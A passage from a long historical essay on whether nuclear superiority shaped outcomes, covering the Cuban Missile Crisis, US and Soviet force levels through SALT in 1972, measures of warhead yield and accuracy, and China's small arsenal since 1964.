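The Soviet Union had more than 550 R-12 and R-14 launchers or missiles, which threatened Europe. Moving some to Cuba would have turned them into strategic weapons years before Soviet factories could produce as many ICBMs. American analysts saw this at the time. In an evaluation published by the U.S. State Department, they concluded from the size of the deployment that Khrushchev wanted a major strategic base rather than a token show of strength.

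Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, the Kennedy administration ran Operation Mongoose, a secret campaign of sabotage against Fidel Castro's government. One serious option listed in a Mongoose paper of July 1962 was to use a provocation as grounds for overthrowing Castro by force. Thomas Blanton, introducing a collection of documents from the Cold War International History Project (2024), writes that the Mongoose files strengthened the Soviet and Cuban claim that defending Cuba was Khrushchev's main motive. McNamara read some of the files before a 1989 conference in Moscow, where he said that a Cuban leader might well have expected an invasion.

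The forces Khrushchev sent suggest that he had both aims. He sent nearly 42,000 troops, 80 nuclear cruise missiles with a range of 50 to 60 miles, and 12 nuclear rockets with an even shorter range, all useful for fighting an invasion. The R-14s would not have helped fight an invasion, though their threat to American cities might have deterred one. But with several hundred ICBMs, Khrushchev could have made that threat from Soviet territory. His inferiority in long-range missiles therefore seems to be a necessary part of the explanation.

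Khrushchev may not have weighed the strategic balance carefully. The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok studied Soviet defense ministry documents that Russia declassified in 2022, and the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* quotes their verdict that the deployment was "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble". The American lead gave Khrushchev a reason to take a risk that a more secure leader might have avoided.

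### Whether superiority made Kennedy bolder

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the ExComm's meetings. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the tapes as a candid record because only Kennedy and possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general, knew about them. Kennedy's own remarks deserve a little more suspicion because he knew he was being recorded.

When discussing how the missiles in Cuba affected the strategic balance, Kennedy asked, "What difference does it make? They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." The Joint Chiefs had told him in 1961 that some Soviet weapons would get through even if the United States attacked first.

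McNamara's advice on the first evening supports the same conclusion. Analysts had found evidence of 16 to 24 missiles and thought they might be ready within two weeks. According to the transcript in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, McNamara said that attacking once the missiles had a nuclear capability would be so dangerous that "we would decide against it". He was telling the president that two dozen missiles could deter a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

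General Taylor, now the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to find all the targets and then destroy them in one heavy attack, but he warned President Kennedy that an air strike would never get everything. On October 21 General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the tactical air forces, told the president that even in the best conditions an air strike would probably miss some of the known missiles. Robert Kennedy objected that the Soviet response was unpredictable and might lead to general nuclear war. The president announced the blockade the next day. He also told congressional leaders who wanted stronger action that invading Cuba would be "one hell of a gamble", according to the National Security Archive's description of a recording.

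*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of key ExComm members and finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial influence on their choices. This supports the view that Kennedy's government paid more attention to the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate than to the size of the American nuclear lead.

The Joint Chiefs were more confident and favored attacking whether or not the missiles were ready, because they presumed the Soviet Union would not start a nuclear war against the United States. American nuclear superiority was an obvious reason to think so. Kennedy knew of it too. Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, recalled that the president was told the advantage was at least four to one in ICBMs and perhaps eight to one overall.

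Kennedy also took risks. He promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a missile from Cuba, and the air force kept dozens of nuclear-armed B-52s in the air. General Power sent his commanders an unencoded message about the alert so that the Soviets would hear it. These moves show that American officials used the nuclear forces to pressure Khrushchev, but a president with a much smaller lead could have made the same threats. Kennedy had strong reasons to act that had little to do with the odds of winning a war. In his speech, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), he said that the United States had to reject the Soviet change to the status quo if others were ever to trust its courage and commitments.

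### Why Khrushchev withdrew

The best Soviet evidence is a set of notes that Vladimir Malin, an aide to Khrushchev, took at meetings of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's governing committee. According to Blanton, they show that Khrushchev began to pull back almost immediately after Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev turned around ships still on their way to Cuba and told his commanders there not to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow.

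The journalist Michael Dobbs found that there was no "eyeball to eyeball" confrontation on October 24, the day Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, supposedly used that phrase and said the other fellow had just blinked. Khrushchev had recalled the Soviet ships on October 23, and they were more than 500 nautical miles away. The recall also came before Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, so that alert cannot have started his retreat, though it may have sped it up.

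Khrushchev was plainly afraid of war. In his letter of October 26 he told Kennedy that he had taken part in two wars and knew that war ends only after it has "rolled through cities and villages". The next day a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Khrushchev's permission, and Khrushchev learned that Castro was urging a nuclear strike on the United States. But it is hard to tell whether he feared American superiority or simply nuclear war. He once joked that missiles were not cucumbers, since one could not eat them and needed only a certain number to ward off an attack. On October 27 he also added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which would be odd if the balance of forces had already defeated him.

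The balance in the Caribbean was a more immediate problem for Khrushchev. The US Air Force alone could fly more than 700 sorties a day against Cuba, and most American officers thought conventional forces would be enough to defeat the Soviet troops there. The US Navy lay between those troops and any help. If Kennedy invaded, Khrushchev would probably lose both the missiles and Cuba, unless he was willing to use nuclear weapons.

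American local superiority was less secure than officials in Washington thought. They estimated Soviet troop numbers at about a quarter of the true figure and did not know that nuclear warheads were on the island. By October 24 there were 158, including 98 for the cruise missiles, rockets and light bombers that would have been used against an invasion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* judges that if the Americans had invaded, Soviet forces would most likely have used these 98 against the landing force and the American base at Guantánamo. Khrushchev had forbidden this, but his commanders could probably have fired the weapons anyway. That risk gave him another reason to settle before the Americans landed.

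### The Jupiter trade

The United States had put 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey and 30 in Italy. They stood on open launch pads, where a sniper could have disabled one with a single bullet. Kennedy had asked the Pentagon in August to look into removing them. On October 27, while the Joint Chiefs were urging an invasion, he pointed out that the United States could have got the missiles out of Cuba by trading the ones in Turkey. He said on tape that if that became part of the record, "then you don't have a very good war".

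That evening Robert Kennedy offered the trade to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on condition that it stay secret. The president also prepared a fallback that only Rusk knew about. If the offer failed, a former United Nations official would ask U Thant, the secretary-general, to propose the same exchange publicly, and the president could then accept it. Khrushchev agreed the next morning, so Rusk never needed the fallback. By late April 1963 the Americans had taken down the last Jupiter in Turkey.

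American officials hid the deal for years. On October 30 Robert Kennedy returned a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned it, explaining that publication could ruin his political career. McNamara denied to Congress that there had been a trade. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, revealed in 1969 that the Jupiters had been discussed, but, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* notes, it said their removal could not be part of an explicit exchange. Sorensen, who edited the book after Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that he had cut a much clearer account. As a result, people outside government who studied the crisis believed for a generation that American strength had won more, while conceding less, than it really had.

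Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that the settlement left the Soviet Union better off than before it sent the missiles, since it gained the removal of the Jupiters and the promise not to invade. They find this hard to reconcile with American superiority in both nuclear and conventional forces. But the United States gave up little. The fifteen Jupiters were obsolete and a tiny part of an arsenal of 3,500 weapons, and a Polaris submarine with 16 better missiles visited Turkey the following April. The trade is stronger evidence about Kennedy's state of mind, because he was willing to give up something he had publicly refused to bargain over when the alternative was attacking with a large numerical advantage.

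### The argument over superiority

In 1982 McNamara, Rusk, Sorensen, Gilpatric, George Ball and McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, published a joint statement saying that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor in the crisis and that none of them had ever looked to the nuclear balance for comfort. Bell and Macdonald advise some caution about the statement, because the six had served a Democratic president and opposed the arms buildup of the Republican president, Ronald Reagan. But McNamara's warning of October 16 and Kennedy's remark about being blown up anyway were taped in 1962, long before the debate over Reagan's policies.

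Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, makes the opposite case in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He argues that a stronger nuclear force lowers the cost a country expects to pay in a nuclear war, which makes its leaders more willing to run risks in a crisis. If V is the value of getting one's way and C is the cost of a nuclear war, a leader should be willing to stand firm as long as the chance of war, p, satisfies

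p < V/C.

If superiority halves C, the leading state can accept twice the risk. Kroenig's argument holds if Kennedy expected to lose less in a nuclear war than Khrushchev did, even if Kennedy did not think he could win one with acceptable losses.

McNamara and his colleagues could answer that C was enormous for the United States in any case. Suppose a president would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that killed 100 million Americans. By the formula, he would accept 2 in 1,000 if the war killed 50 million. Kennedy put the chance of war in October 1962 at "between one out of three and even", according to Russia Matters' *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*. At odds that high, a difference of 1 in 1,000 would hardly have mattered. His estimate may have been exaggerated, but it also suggests that he had not chosen a level of risk the way the formula assumes.

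Some of the worst risks were outside both leaders' control. On October 27 an American U-2 strayed over Siberia, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. The same day American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. A larger American arsenal gave no protection against such mistakes, and the navy's dominance at sea had helped create the submarine incident.

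The historian Marc Trachtenberg takes a position between the two in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985). He found no evidence that Kennedy and his advisers counted weapons and chose a tough policy on that basis, but he concluded that the strategic balance mattered. Like Kroenig, he points to officials who thought superiority helped and to the Soviet leaders' caution. For example, Khrushchev did not respond to the blockade by moving against West Berlin, even though he had a local advantage there.

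Soviet caution is good evidence that Khrushchev feared a nuclear war, but Kennedy was cautious too. If the ratio of forces had been the main influence, the stronger side should have worried much less. Kennedy did go further than Khrushchev in openly putting his forces on alert, which fits Trachtenberg's view, though Norris warns that historians still know little about Soviet alerts. Trachtenberg also thought the influence of the nuclear balance in 1962 revealed little about what nuclear policy a government should adopt.

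Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, wrote in a 2018 review of Kroenig's book that it is still hard to know whether nuclear superiority or conventional superiority around Cuba did more to decide the outcome. The United States had both, so political scientists cannot separate their effects from this crisis alone and have tried to do it by comparing the crisis with others.

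## 1963 to 1972, when the Soviet Union reached parity

In 1963 the United States still had at least twice as many strategic nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and McNamara expected it to keep that advantage for the rest of the decade. But a secret study for Kennedy found that neither country could start a nuclear war without losing tens of millions of its own people. The Soviet Union caught up in ICBMs about six years later, and in 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. Long before then, the United States could no longer expect an acceptable outcome in a war, even with superior forces. American officials kept looking for ways to make superiority usable again, and scholars still disagree about whether they could have succeeded.

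### The evaluation of 1963

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small group under the National Security Council, estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. Its *Oral Report* (1963) examined hypothetical wars in each year from 1964 to 1968, some started by each country. The staff assumed that both sides had been on high alert for days and that American planners knew the locations of at least 90 percent of Soviet ICBM sites. The table gives the results for 1964.

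| Who strikes first | Soviet weapons that reach the United States | Megatons | American deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 409 | 2,584 | 93 million |
| United States | 108 | 662 | 63 million |

A US first strike would have stopped about three-quarters of the Soviet weapons but prevented only about a third of the American deaths, because Soviet commanders would have aimed their few remaining weapons at cities, where each one would kill the most people. About 140 million Soviet citizens would have died whether the United States struck first or second.

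The projections for later years were worse, with 134 million American deaths in 1968 if the Soviet Union struck first. These projections are less reliable, because the staff assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy 100-megaton weapons from 1965. It never built such a force. Norris and Cochran estimate that the largest warhead on the SS-9, the heaviest Soviet missile of the 1960s, had a yield of 18 to 25 megatons. The 1964 result does not depend on the staff's assumption.

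The staff also modeled a much stronger American force for 1968. In the model, an American first strike destroyed 98 percent of the known protected Soviet missiles and 99 percent of the unprotected ones. Air defenses let through only 5 percent of the bombs and air-launched missiles, antimissile defenses covered 23 cities, and 34 million people in those cities had blast shelters. The Soviet Union still delivered 106 weapons, from submarines, undiscovered missile sites and the few bombers that got through, and 51 million Americans died.

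According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the group's 1962 report found that the balance after a war would favor the United States whichever side attacked first. In 1963 the group found no such advantage, and after a briefing that September, Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

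The group's damage estimates changed less between 1962 and 1963 than its conclusion did. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), a dissertation on how nuclear rivals judge their own vulnerability, compares the two reports. The 1962 report projected 47 to 93 million American deaths, and the 1963 report projected 63 to 134 million. In both, the United States would have had more forces left than the Soviet Union. The group treated that as a favorable outcome in 1962 but gave more weight to the deaths in 1963. If 47 million deaths were already too many, the United States had lost the ability to use its superiority before the government said so.

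Soon after Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy, McNamara explicitly distinguished nuclear superiority from the ability to win a nuclear war. The State Department's *Summary Record of the 520th Meeting of the National Security Council* records him putting the American advantage at two and a half or three to one and saying that it would not fall below two to one in the 1960s. He added that neither side would win a nuclear war, since each would lose 50 to 100 million people. He did not think this ruled out smaller uses of force, such as stopping convoys on the road to Berlin. Rusk had raised a similar worry in September, arguing that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might push the other too far.

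### Why the United States stopped building launchers

The American missile force reached its full size in 1967, with 1,054 ICBMs on land and 656 SLBMs on 41 submarines. Milne traces the choice of about 1,000 Minutemen partly to a study that the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a research body serving the Joint Chiefs, completed shortly before Kennedy took office. Its analysts calculated that missiles beyond roughly that number would not increase the damage the United States could do to major Soviet cities in a second strike. McNamara saw the merit of the White House staff's case for a smaller force but told Kennedy that 950 was the lowest number he could propose and "not get murdered" by Congress.

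The returns diminished because a planner attacks the largest cities first. Each further missile goes to a smaller town or to a target that another missile has probably destroyed. According to two of his aides quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara judged that the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry in retaliation was enough. He called this ability "assured destruction". In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he said that 400 one-megaton weapons would more than meet the standard, and that American alert forces alone carried over 2,200.

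More weapons might still have been worth buying if they could have protected Americans by destroying Soviet missiles before launch. The air force wanted enough weapons to attempt this, a strategy called damage limitation. In 1962 McNamara told Kennedy that even under the best conditions, the air force's proposal would hold American deaths to about 50 million, or 27 percent of the population. He considered that unacceptable. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had suggested that 10 percent might be a reasonable limit. Nitze, who worked for McNamara, thought the United States should at least make sure it would come out of a war in a better position than the Soviet Union. McNamara replied that the idea meant nothing to him when each side could destroy the other's civilization.

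In the 1967 speech, McNamara also argued that a large numerical lead in weapons no longer gave a country political control or diplomatic leverage. He pointed out that Soviet leaders had put pressure on Berlin and supported the war in Korea when the United States was much further ahead. He had an interest in this conclusion because he was defending his decision to stop adding missiles. But he had been saying much the same in private since 1961, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs.

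### The Soviet build-up

The Soviet Union had about 220 ICBM launchers in 1965, by Norris and Cochran's count, nearly two-thirds of them at unprotected sites. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) estimates that on October 1, 1972, it had 1,527 ICBM launchers, about seven times the 1965 number, as well as 516 SLBM launchers and 195 heavy bombers and tankers. The ICBM figure includes 120 launchers that may have been meant for European targets, although their missiles could reach the United States.

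CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union built up its long-range forces mainly because its leaders saw in the early 1960s that these forces were conspicuously weaker than those of the United States, their most dangerous rival, and wanted at least to match them. Khrushchev had tried to narrow the gap quickly by placing missiles in Cuba. After that failed, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, funded a slower approach, building ICBMs in large numbers.

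Large numbers also made it more likely that many missiles would survive an American first strike. Most of the new ones were in underground silos, and by October 1972 the Soviet navy had 27 submarines of a new class with 16 missiles each. The CIA did not think the whole program followed a careful plan. It described a system in which the armed forces and the arms industry had great influence, and programs continued unless a political leader stopped them.

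American officials were slow to see how large the build-up would be. Analysts had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in 1960, but now they predicted too few. In April 1965 McNamara told an interviewer that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were no longer trying to compete. A *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* later raised the forecast for the 1968 fiscal year to between 600 and 700 Soviet ICBM launchers, up from the 514 to 582 that the intelligence agencies had predicted in 1965. The total passed 1,000 at about the end of 1968.

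The new missiles were good enough for retaliation but poor for a first strike. The SS-11 was by far the most numerous. It had a CEP of about one nautical mile, so it could destroy cities and airfields but few missiles in silos. The larger SS-9 was more accurate, and the CIA thought Soviet designers had meant it to attack Minuteman silos. Yet most of the deployed SS-9s were a heavier version that had never flown far enough in tests to reach a Minuteman base. CIA analysts believed that its crews could extend the range, but that the Soviet Union would still need several times as many SS-9s to threaten the whole Minuteman force.

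By 1972, each country had a secure second strike, so neither could disarm the other. The CIA said that parity could not be measured objectively and was "essentially a state of mind". Soviet negotiators' statements suggested that their leaders believed the Soviet Union had reached it.

### The agreements of 1972

President Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, the first results of SALT. The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers for five years. The table gives the ceilings that Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described to the Senate in March 1973. Seik circulated his testimony to NATO officials in *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (1973).

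| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers at first | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers at most | 710 | 950 |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,359 |
| Bombers | no limit | no limit |
| Warheads on each missile | no limit | no limit |

A country could reach the higher ceiling on submarine missiles only by giving up old ICBMs. The United States could exchange its 54 Titans for submarine missiles and go from 656 to 710. The Soviet Union could exchange about 210 older ICBMs and go from 740 to 950. The exchange left the total number of missiles unchanged but moved some from land to submarines, where they would be harder to destroy.

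The ceilings were unequal because they roughly froze what each country had built or was building. The United States had no new launchers under construction, whereas the Soviet Union had many. The two sides disagreed about how many modern missile submarines the Soviet Union had in service or under construction. American analysts counted 42, but Soviet negotiators said there were 48, because they included large sections that workers were building away from the main yards. The United States kept a large lead in bombers, which the agreement did not limit, and it could still put more warheads on its missiles.

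The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country 200 launchers for missiles that could shoot down incoming warheads, 100 around its capital and 100 around one ICBM field. McNamara had pressed for such limits in June 1967, when Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in New Jersey. According to the National Security Archive (2021), McNamara explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defenses were destabilizing.

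In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara reasoned that if the United States built a heavy defense, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out. The 1963 evaluation had already found that Soviet forces could avoid the defenses of 23 American cities by exploding 136 ten-megaton warheads on the ground outside them. The fallout would kill 47 million people in those cities, though simple shelters could save 30 million of them.

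### Yield, accuracy and multiple warheads

Moorer told the Senate that the Soviet Union was ahead in delivery vehicles and far ahead in total megatons, and that the United States led only in warheads. All three statements were true, but total megatons are a poor measure of destructive power. Since blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, the area destroyed grows with yield to the power of two-thirds, and analysts therefore used equivalent megatonnage. For N warheads, each with a yield of Y megatons, it is

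EMT = N × Y^(2/3).

American submarine missiles show the difference between total yield and EMT. The larger warhead on the Polaris A-2 had a yield of 1.2 megatons and an EMT of 1.13. Its successor, Poseidon, could carry ten warheads of about 0.05 megatons each, with a combined yield of 0.5 megatons and an EMT of 10 × 0.05^(2/3), or 1.36. Converting a submarine from the A-2 to Poseidon cut its total yield by more than half but increased the area it could devastate.

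Accuracy hardly matters in an attack on a large city, but it matters a great deal against a concrete silo. Analysts compared warheads for that purpose by their lethality,

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²,

with the CEP in nautical miles. Take a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of half a mile, so that K is 1/0.25, or 4. Doubling the yield raises K to 6.3. Halving the CEP raises it to 16, and the designer would need an eight-megaton warhead to achieve the same result through yield alone.

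K determines the chance of destroying a silo. The earlier formula for bombing accuracy, 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²), gives this chance when r is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and (r/CEP)² is then proportional to K. If a warhead has a 30 percent chance of destroying a silo, doubling its yield raises the chance to 1 − 0.7^1.59, or 43 percent. Halving its CEP instead raises it to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent.

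This made small disagreements about accuracy important. American agencies' estimates of the CEP of the main SS-9 versions in tests ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 nautical miles. The lower figure gives about three times the lethality of the higher one, so analysts with the same count of missiles could disagree about whether the Minuteman force was in danger. Adding up K for a whole arsenal is also misleading, because an attacker can destroy a silo only once and lethality doesn't help against a submarine the attacker cannot find.

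The United States stayed ahead in warheads because it put MIRVs on its missiles first. Moorer's 1973 list of launchers, some of which were still being converted, included 230 Minuteman IIIs with up to three warheads each and 320 Poseidon launchers. Norris and Cochran think each Poseidon carried nine warheads on average. If each Minuteman III carried three and every other missile counts as one warhead, the ICBMs had 824 + 230 × 3 = 1,514 warheads and the submarine missiles had 336 + 320 × 9 = 3,216. Some Soviet missiles also carried three warheads, but Moorer had no conclusive evidence that the Soviets could aim them at separate targets.

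| | Missile launchers | Separately aimed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1973 | 1,710 | about 4,700 |
| Soviet Union, 1973 | 2,358 | about 2,400 |
| United States, as planned for 1976 | 1,710 | about 6,800 |

The United States thus had about 650 fewer launchers than the Soviet Union and twice as many missile warheads. But MIRVs made a first strike against silos look more promising. If two countries each had 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and an attacker needed two warheads for every silo, it could fire its whole force and destroy only half of the enemy's. With three accurate warheads on each missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads. Moorer warned that the 300 or so heavy Soviet missiles permitted by the Interim Agreement would be a much greater threat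 to American silos if they had MIRVs.

### The argument over the nuclear revolution

In July 1974 Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, asked reporters in Moscow what in the name of God strategic superiority was, and what anyone could do with it when both sides had so many weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the fullest case for Kissinger's skepticism in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat its enemy's army to be able to destroy the enemy's cities. Once both sides have a secure second strike, the loser of a nuclear exchange can still destroy the winner. Jervis concluded that extra weapons then add little to a state's power, and that the outcome of a crisis depends mainly on which side cares more and is more willing to run risks. He knew that governments had not acted on this view, and he criticized American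 strategy for it.

Nitze thought the balance still mattered. In a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he described a war in which the Soviet Union used part of its force to destroy American ICBMs and bombers. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. If he attacked Soviet cities, the Soviet Union could attack American cities with its remaining missiles. Nitze feared that a president who foresaw this would give way in a crisis before anyone fired a weapon. Kissinger came to regret his question, and in 1979 he warned that a future Soviet leadership might find a use for superiority if the United States stopped competing.

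Nitze's scenario shows why a president might hesitate to retaliate, but it gives Soviet leaders little reason to feel safe in attacking. They would have risked their country's survival on the president's restraint, even though their attack on a thousand silos would have killed millions of Americans through fallout. The president could still have retaliated with missile submarines, most of which were at sea at any time. A single Poseidon submarine could carry about 140 warheads.

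More recent critics of Jervis argue that the stalemate was less secure than he thought. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), describe how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines by sound and worked on ways to find mobile missiles. Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders used both new weapons and arms control to steer the competition toward technologies in which the United States was strong. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that a secure second strike is hard to build and can be lost, because better sensors and more accurate weapons help an attacker. They think governments therefore had good reason to keep competing.

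Milne's findings support part of this criticism. She thinks the technical basis for a lasting stalemate existed by the early to mid-1960s, but that neither government ever fully accepted that it would last, so each kept trying to escape it. Kaysen had predicted in June 1961 that a country might briefly be able to disarm its rival, but that the rival would catch up and nobody would be sure enough of the advantage to use it.

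The critics have shown that the search for a usable advantage continued, and that Soviet leaders had reason to worry about it. It is harder to show that anyone found one. The 1963 evaluation assumed an almost perfectly accurate American first strike and still projected 51 million American deaths. By the 1970s, better intelligence might have located more Soviet submarines, but the United States would also have had to destroy many more Soviet weapons. A lead in accuracy or submarine tracking could frighten the other side and force it to spend money, but no American president is known to have thought it would let him fight a nuclear war with acceptable losses.

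### Soviet conduct and the alert of 1973

If American nuclear superiority had been restraining Soviet leaders, they should have become bolder once it was gone. The first serious test came after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. By October 24, despite a ceasefire, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together and warned Nixon that he might otherwise act alone. Soviet airborne divisions were already on alert.

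Kissinger and a few other officials met that night while Nixon was in his rooms, and they raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, one level below the alert of the Cuban crisis. They also alerted an airborne division and recalled B-52s from Guam. The next day the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations force without American or Soviet troops, and Brezhnev sent no divisions to Egypt.

The alert may have had little to do with this. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Kremlin's meetings during the war, later wrote that the leadership had not decided to send troops and was surprised by the American reaction. Soviet leaders chose not to answer with an alert of their own. In 1962, by contrast, the Soviets had also raised their nuclear alert levels, though less than the Americans did, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Kissinger was also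 pressing Israel to spare the trapped Egyptian army, which gave Brezhnev much of what he wanted, as the Jupiter trade had for Khrushchev.

Brezhnev's threat is weak evidence that parity had made Soviet leaders bolder, because Kosygin had made a similar one when the United States was still far ahead. On June 10, 1967, near the end of the Six-Day War, Kosygin warned Johnson that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson moved American warships toward the Syrian coast, and the fighting stopped that day. The 1973 crisis followed much the same course. The Soviet Union had by then reached parity in missile launchers, but American officials were just as willing to answer a Soviet threat with a military signal.

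Soviet leaders intervened more often outside Europe later in the 1970s. They supplied and transported Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 and in Ethiopia from 1977, and they invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Parity may have given them confidence. But they had also acquired the ships and transport aircraft for distant operations, and after Vietnam the US Congress was reluctant to oppose Soviet interventions with force. Khrushchev's challenges in Berlin and Cuba had been more dangerous to the United States than any of these interventions, and he had made them when the Soviet Union was far behind in nuclear weapons.

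## China's small arsenal since 1964

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union spent two decades building up to parity with the United States, but China kept an arsenal many times smaller than either of theirs for more than fifty years. American officials considered destroying the Chinese program before the first test and decided against it. In 1969 Soviet leaders threatened to attack China's few nuclear weapons, which led China to negotiate but did not settle the border dispute. Chinese leaders long assumed that no enemy would attack if even a few Chinese missiles might survive to hit back. Since about 2020 they have been building far more missiles and warheads, so they may no longer think that a few are enough.

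### The numbers

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 620 warheads, and the 2025 edition estimated about 600. Estimates for the early decades are much rougher.

| | China | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | a few at most | 31,139 | 6,129 |
| About 1970 | fewer than 10 missiles and a few bombers | 26,008 | 11,643 |
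| Early 1980s | 150 to 360 | 24,104 | 30,062 |
| 2013 | about 250 | 4,650 | 4,480 |
| 2025 | about 600 | 5,177 | 5,459 |

The range for the early 1980s comes from a 1984 US Defense Intelligence Agency study that Kristensen and colleagues consider inaccurate. The American and Russian figures for 2025, from Breaking Defense (2025), include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, but the earlier figures do not. The American lead over China fell from roughly 100 to 1 in the early 1980s to about 19 to 1 in 2013, mostly because the United States got rid of four-fifths of its weapons.

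American forecasts of the growth of China's arsenal were too high for decades. The 1984 study projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and a 1999 study projected over 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon counted a little over 200. Forecasts from the past few years have been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate, but that is plainly wrong for the older forecasts.

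China could not hit the continental United States for its first seventeen years as a nuclear power. The DF-5A, an ICBM with a range of 12,000 kilometers, entered service in 1981, according to Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*.

### American plans to stop the first test

Mao ordered a full-scale bomb program in January 1955, during the first crisis over the islands off Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that he knew China could not easily neutralize American nuclear strength but thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing. The Soviet Union helped at first, then ended its aid without delivering the sample bomb it had promised.

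Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than almost anything else in foreign policy. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban was to halt or delay the Chinese program. That April the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China accept a ban. The options ranged from propaganda to a blockade, conventional bombing of nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. LeMay, their acting chairman, called open force unrealistic because China might sign a treaty and then break it, and an attack might lead to a wider war. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether force led to escalation or a quick Chinese surrender.

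In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev, who wasn't interested. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Kennedy's officials then discussed commando raids with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Kennedy asked whether several hundred men could really fly to plants deep inside China without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

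In a study of October 1963, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia. Chinese leaders would have good reason to stay cautious because American forces could reach China while theirs could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he assessed the proposed attacks on China's nuclear plants. Destroying the known plants would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, but it would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defenses. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. In terms of the earlier formula for preventive war, the chance of removing the threat for good was low, and the harm from waiting was tolerable.

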